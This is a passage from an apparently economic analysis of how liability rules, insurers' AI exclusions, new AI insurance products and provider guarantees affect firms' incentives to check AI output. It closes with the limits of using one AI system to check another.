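| Share of harm the firm pays for (ℓ) | Spending on checks | Work left unchecked | Harm | Cost to the firm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
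| 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 1 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 50% | 5 | 1.69 | 5.69 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The firm in the first section's example expected to pay $250 for an error that did $2,000 of harm, so its ℓ was 0.125. On these curves, it would leave 80% of its work unchecked.

Better AI may not reduce the harm. If τ rises enough to halve the risk from 10 to 5, a firm with an ℓ of 0.2 stops checking, and the harm stays at 5. Society gains only the 0.69 that the firm no longer spends on checks. The harm stays exactly the same because of the curve used in this example, but in the model firms always spend less on checking as the AI's aims get closer to the user's.

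Catalini and colleagues' model explains why firms check less when ℓ falls. They do not estimate these curves from data, so the model cannot predict how much less firms in any real industry would check.

### How careless firms undercut careful ones

Suppose a firm bears 20% of the harm from its errors (ℓ = 0.2) and its clients bear the rest. A careful firm that checks 90% of its work spends 2.30 on checks and 0.20 on errors, for a total of 2.50. A rival that checks half has total costs of 1.69. A client who could tell them apart would pay the careful firm the extra 0.81, because the client's losses would fall from 4 to 0.8. But a client who can't see who checks will choose the cheaper firm. This is Shavell's point about product safety, applied to AI work. If the harm falls on outsiders instead, such as rejected job applicants, clients have little reason to pay for checks even when they can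 see them.

Catalini and colleagues add that a firm's checks also produce tools, precedents and knowledge about how AI fails, which its rivals can use without paying. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the checking.

A promise to pay for errors could help clients tell the firms apart. If the careful firm promises to cover all its clients' losses, its costs rise to 3.30. The careless firm's costs would rise to 5.69 if it made the same promise but still checked only half its work. The careful firm can then win clients by offering a guarantee at a price the careless firm can match only by checking more.

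Once failures become expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell an "indemnified outcome", a result that comes with the seller's promise to pay if it is wrong. The winners would be companies with enough money to pay claims and enough data on past failures to check output cheaply.

### American insurers' AI exclusions

Until recently, firms often had cover for AI errors because their ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that they never priced it.

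In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The first removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for injury and damage under separate policies for products and completed work.

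Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for products and completed work, is broadly worded. It excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", and makes no exception for output that somebody checked. If an engineer uses a chatbot for part of a design and a wall collapses, the insurer could argue that the damage arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay, even if a colleague had checked the calculations. Lyons expects many disputes over what the exclusions cover.

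These forms would not affect most of the earlier cases, because general liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and defamation. Lawyers and consultants rely on professional liability policies, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading to those policies too. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and management policies. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing technology and employment policies, sometimes by quietly changing a definition.

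The number of policies that exclude AI-related damages is unknown. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to add such exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

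Insurers worry most about one fault producing many claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and their claims all come from a single shared fault, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers.

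The forecast could still be right despite the exclusions. Lyons points out that insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies about 20 years ago and then built a large market in separate cyber insurance. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Chubb CEO Greenberg* that Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, thinks insurers can handle AI as they have handled earlier new risks. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, because almost every business now uses AI and a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

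### The new market in AI cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of which expressly cover some AI losses. The oldest, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018. It backs an AI developer's guarantee to its customers and pays if, for example, the system becomes less accurate as real data drift from its training data.

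Several newer sellers offer liability cover:

- Armilla, whose backers include insurers at Lloyd's of London, started in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.
- AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit.
- Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's insurers, began selling cover for mid-sized firms in January 2026.
- HSB, part of Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026.

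The catalogue lists no premiums, so outsiders cannot tell whether a firm that checks its AI output pays less than one that doesn't. The insurance's effect on checking depends on whether it does. Some requirements are public, though. AIUC requires an audit, and Leung and colleagues report that insurers selling cover against employment claims increasingly ask firms to document how they control bias.

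The advertised cover may also be wider than what insurers would pay for. Eight of the products are advertised as covering hallucinations, but Leung and colleagues based their count on public descriptions, not contracts or paid claims, and call it an upper limit. None of the products expressly covers "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval, and several exclusions rule it out. An employer is unlikely to have arranged checks on work it doesn't know was produced by AI.

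A $25 million limit would easily cover the largest court sanction for invented citations described earlier, but not the $300 million hospital shutdown in the previous section. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from that market.

Some of these products fit the forecast well. A developer with aiSure sells a guaranteed result, and Armilla sells a product warranty that AI vendors use to stand out from competitors. The vendor indemnities discussed earlier also fit, at least for copyright claims. But the market is still small, perhaps because few firms expect to pay much for their errors. An airline that owes C$812 when its chatbot misleads a customer does not need a $25 million policy. If low expected losses are the reason, the forecast may be early, because it depends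 on failures having already become expensive.

### How insurance can weaken or enforce checking

A firm that is insured against a loss has less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose the firm in the first section faces ordinary damages of $40,000 for each error that others discover, so a $15 check saves it $36 on average. The table shows how different insurance policies would change that saving.

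| Policy | Saving to the firm from a $15 check | Does it check? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $36 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Firm pays the first $10,000 of each claim | $9 | No |
| Firm pays the first $20,000 of each claim | $18 | Yes |
| Full cover, with $30 off the premium for each checked output | $30 | Yes |

The deductible is the part of each claim that the firm pays itself, and here it must exceed $16,667 to keep the firm checking. A deductible works less well when one fault produces many claims. If the policy treats 100 related claims as a single event, the firm pays a $20,000 deductible once, or $200 per claim, and the average check saves it only 18 cents.

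The premium discount encourages the firm to check without exposing it to large losses. Each check reduces the insurer's expected payments by $36, so the insurer can give a $30 discount and keep $6. But it has to know that the firm is checking. An insurer has a better reason than most regulators to verify more than a signature, because it pays for the errors that a careless reviewer misses. It could plant known errors in the firm's work and base the discount on how many the reviewers catch.

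Trout and colleagues similarly recommend that insurers require tests of AI systems, including deliberate attempts to make them fail, and use the scores when setting premiums. They cite precedents such as Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

It is less clear whether insurers check closely today. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. The questions differed, so the gap could be smaller than it looks, but some insurers may be trusting firms that check very little.

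Audits also cost too much for small policies. If the firm in the example produces 1,000 outputs a month, checking them prevents $432,000 of claims a year, far more than the $5,000 cost of an audit. A firm that produces ten a month prevents only $4,320 of claims, so its insurer is likely to rely on a questionnaire.

Even an insurer with full information has no reason to demand more checking than the law makes worthwhile. At the first section's original sanction of $5,000, no insurer would require the $15 check, because it would prevent only $4.50 of claims. Insurance can therefore do little to prevent errors that nobody discovers.

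Insurance can do more about firms that can't pay. As in the first section, a firm with $16,000 in assets skips the check because it could never pay the full $40,000. An insurer would have to pay the whole claim, so it would offer a discount large enough to make the firm check. But much of the premium would cover losses the firm could never have paid itself, so it has little reason to buy full cover unless the law or its clients require it.

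Exclusions for AI affect large and small firms differently. A large company that loses its cover has to pay for its own errors, so it has more reason to check. A small one may keep using AI uninsured and leave its victims without compensation, or it may stop using AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, stresses that firms may stop using AI, and argues that insurers are now regulating it "by withdrawal".

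### What a provider can credibly promise

A firm could also offer its clients a guarantee without an insurer. In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) argues that the firm's assets, the courts and shared errors between AI models all limit what such a guarantee can achieve. Bauer discloses in his papers that he runs a compliance advisory firm and has written a book for practitioners based on this work.

Suppose a failed project would cost the client $100,000, and the client could prove the failure 80% of the time. To make up for the cases it cannot prove, the client needs a promise of $125,000 ($100,000/0.8) for a proven failure. This is the same formula as the penalty multiplier in the first section, but a contract sets the amount instead of a court.

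Proof becomes harder if the client's reviewer relies on the same AI model as the provider, because the reviewer may miss the same errors. In Bauer's model, the promise has to be at least

v / (θ(1 − ξκ))

where v is the client's loss and θ is the chance of proving a failure with an independent reviewer. The symbol κ is the share of AI errors that models have in common, and ξ is the extent to which the reviewer depends on the provider's model. With κ at 60%, the client needs about $164,000 if ξ is 0.4, and $312,500 if ξ is 1.

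Courts may refuse to enforce a promise that large, because many legal systems limit contract terms that make a party pay much more than the loss it caused. The table uses Bauer's central estimates of the multiple of the loss that each country's courts would enforce.

| Country | Multiple of the loss | Largest enforceable promise | Independent reviewer ($125,000) | Partly shared model ($164,000) | Same model ($312,500) |
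|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | $100,000 | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Austria | 1.5 | $150,000 | Enough | Too low | Too low |
| England | 3 | $300,000 | Enough | Enough | Too low |
| Germany | 10 | $1 million | Enough | Enough | Enough |

Bauer's estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2 to 4 for England, where courts ask whether a payment is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interests. His German figure applies only to terms that businesses negotiate individually, and he puts the figure for standard terms close to 1. The 80% chance of proof is also higher than in several of the earlier cases. A client that discovered only one failure in 20 would need a promise of $2 million, twice the table's limit even for Germany.

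A provider can sometimes bring its promise within the courts' limit by making failures easier to prove. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) suggests logs, audit trails and agreed tests that the work must pass. In the example, raising the chance of proof from 80% to 95% lowers the necessary promise to about $105,000. That is still slightly too much for an American court, but it is within the English limit even at the bottom of Bauer's range.

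The provider must also have the money. If it can pay $3 million and courts enforce three times the loss, its assets become the tighter limit when the loss exceeds $1 million. Bauer compares 24 combinations of six kinds of work and four countries. The provider's ability to pay is the tighter limit in three of them when insurance covers AI errors, and in 11 when it does not. With ξ at 0.4, the number of combinations in which a promise still works falls from 12 to four.

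These counts depend on Bauer's assumption that a provider's own assets are 15% of its insurance cover, and on insurers applying AI exclusions to every policy. The standard exclusions that took effect in January are for general liability, but the providers in his examples rely on professional cover, so the real effect depends on how many professional liability insurers follow Berkley in excluding AI.

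Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a loss of insurance can even lower the amount that courts enforce. He suggests that English courts might allow larger promises to protect a client's interest in having people who can catch the AI's mistakes. If providers can't afford such promises, the courts never see that interest in practice, and restoring the insurance later may not bring the higher limit back. This is speculative, since Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. He also argues that any insured guarantee gives the client no evidence of the provider's skill if the insurer does not monitor the provider.

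### When one AI system checks another

Firms can cut the cost of checking by having a second AI system do it, but the two systems may share errors, as Catalini warned earlier. If they do, the verified share of work in the model appears to rise while τ falls.

Bauer's *Three Ceilings* cites two measurements of this problem. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. In another study, nine AI judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The share of errors that an AI checker would miss depends on the task and the two systems, and neither figure measures it.

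Suppose, though, that a software checker misses every shared error and catches 90% of the others, and that 60% of errors are shared. Its catch rate is then 36% instead of 90%. In the $40,000 example, each check prevents $14.40 of claims instead of $36. If the insurer gave the $30 discount for any kind of check, it would lose $15.60 on every output this software checked.

Bauer proposes a rule that the reviewing system share no model, training data or provider with the system it reviews. That may help only partly, because the research he cites finds that larger and more accurate models make similar errors even when different companies build them. Better record-keeping does not solve the problem either, since a reviewer with the same blind spot will misread even a complete record.

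Some checks, such as looking up a citation in a court database or comparing a payment with a bank's records, avoid the problem because they do not rely on an AI model's judgment. An insurer could safely give a discount for these checks, but it would still need people to judge whether a consultant's advice is sound.
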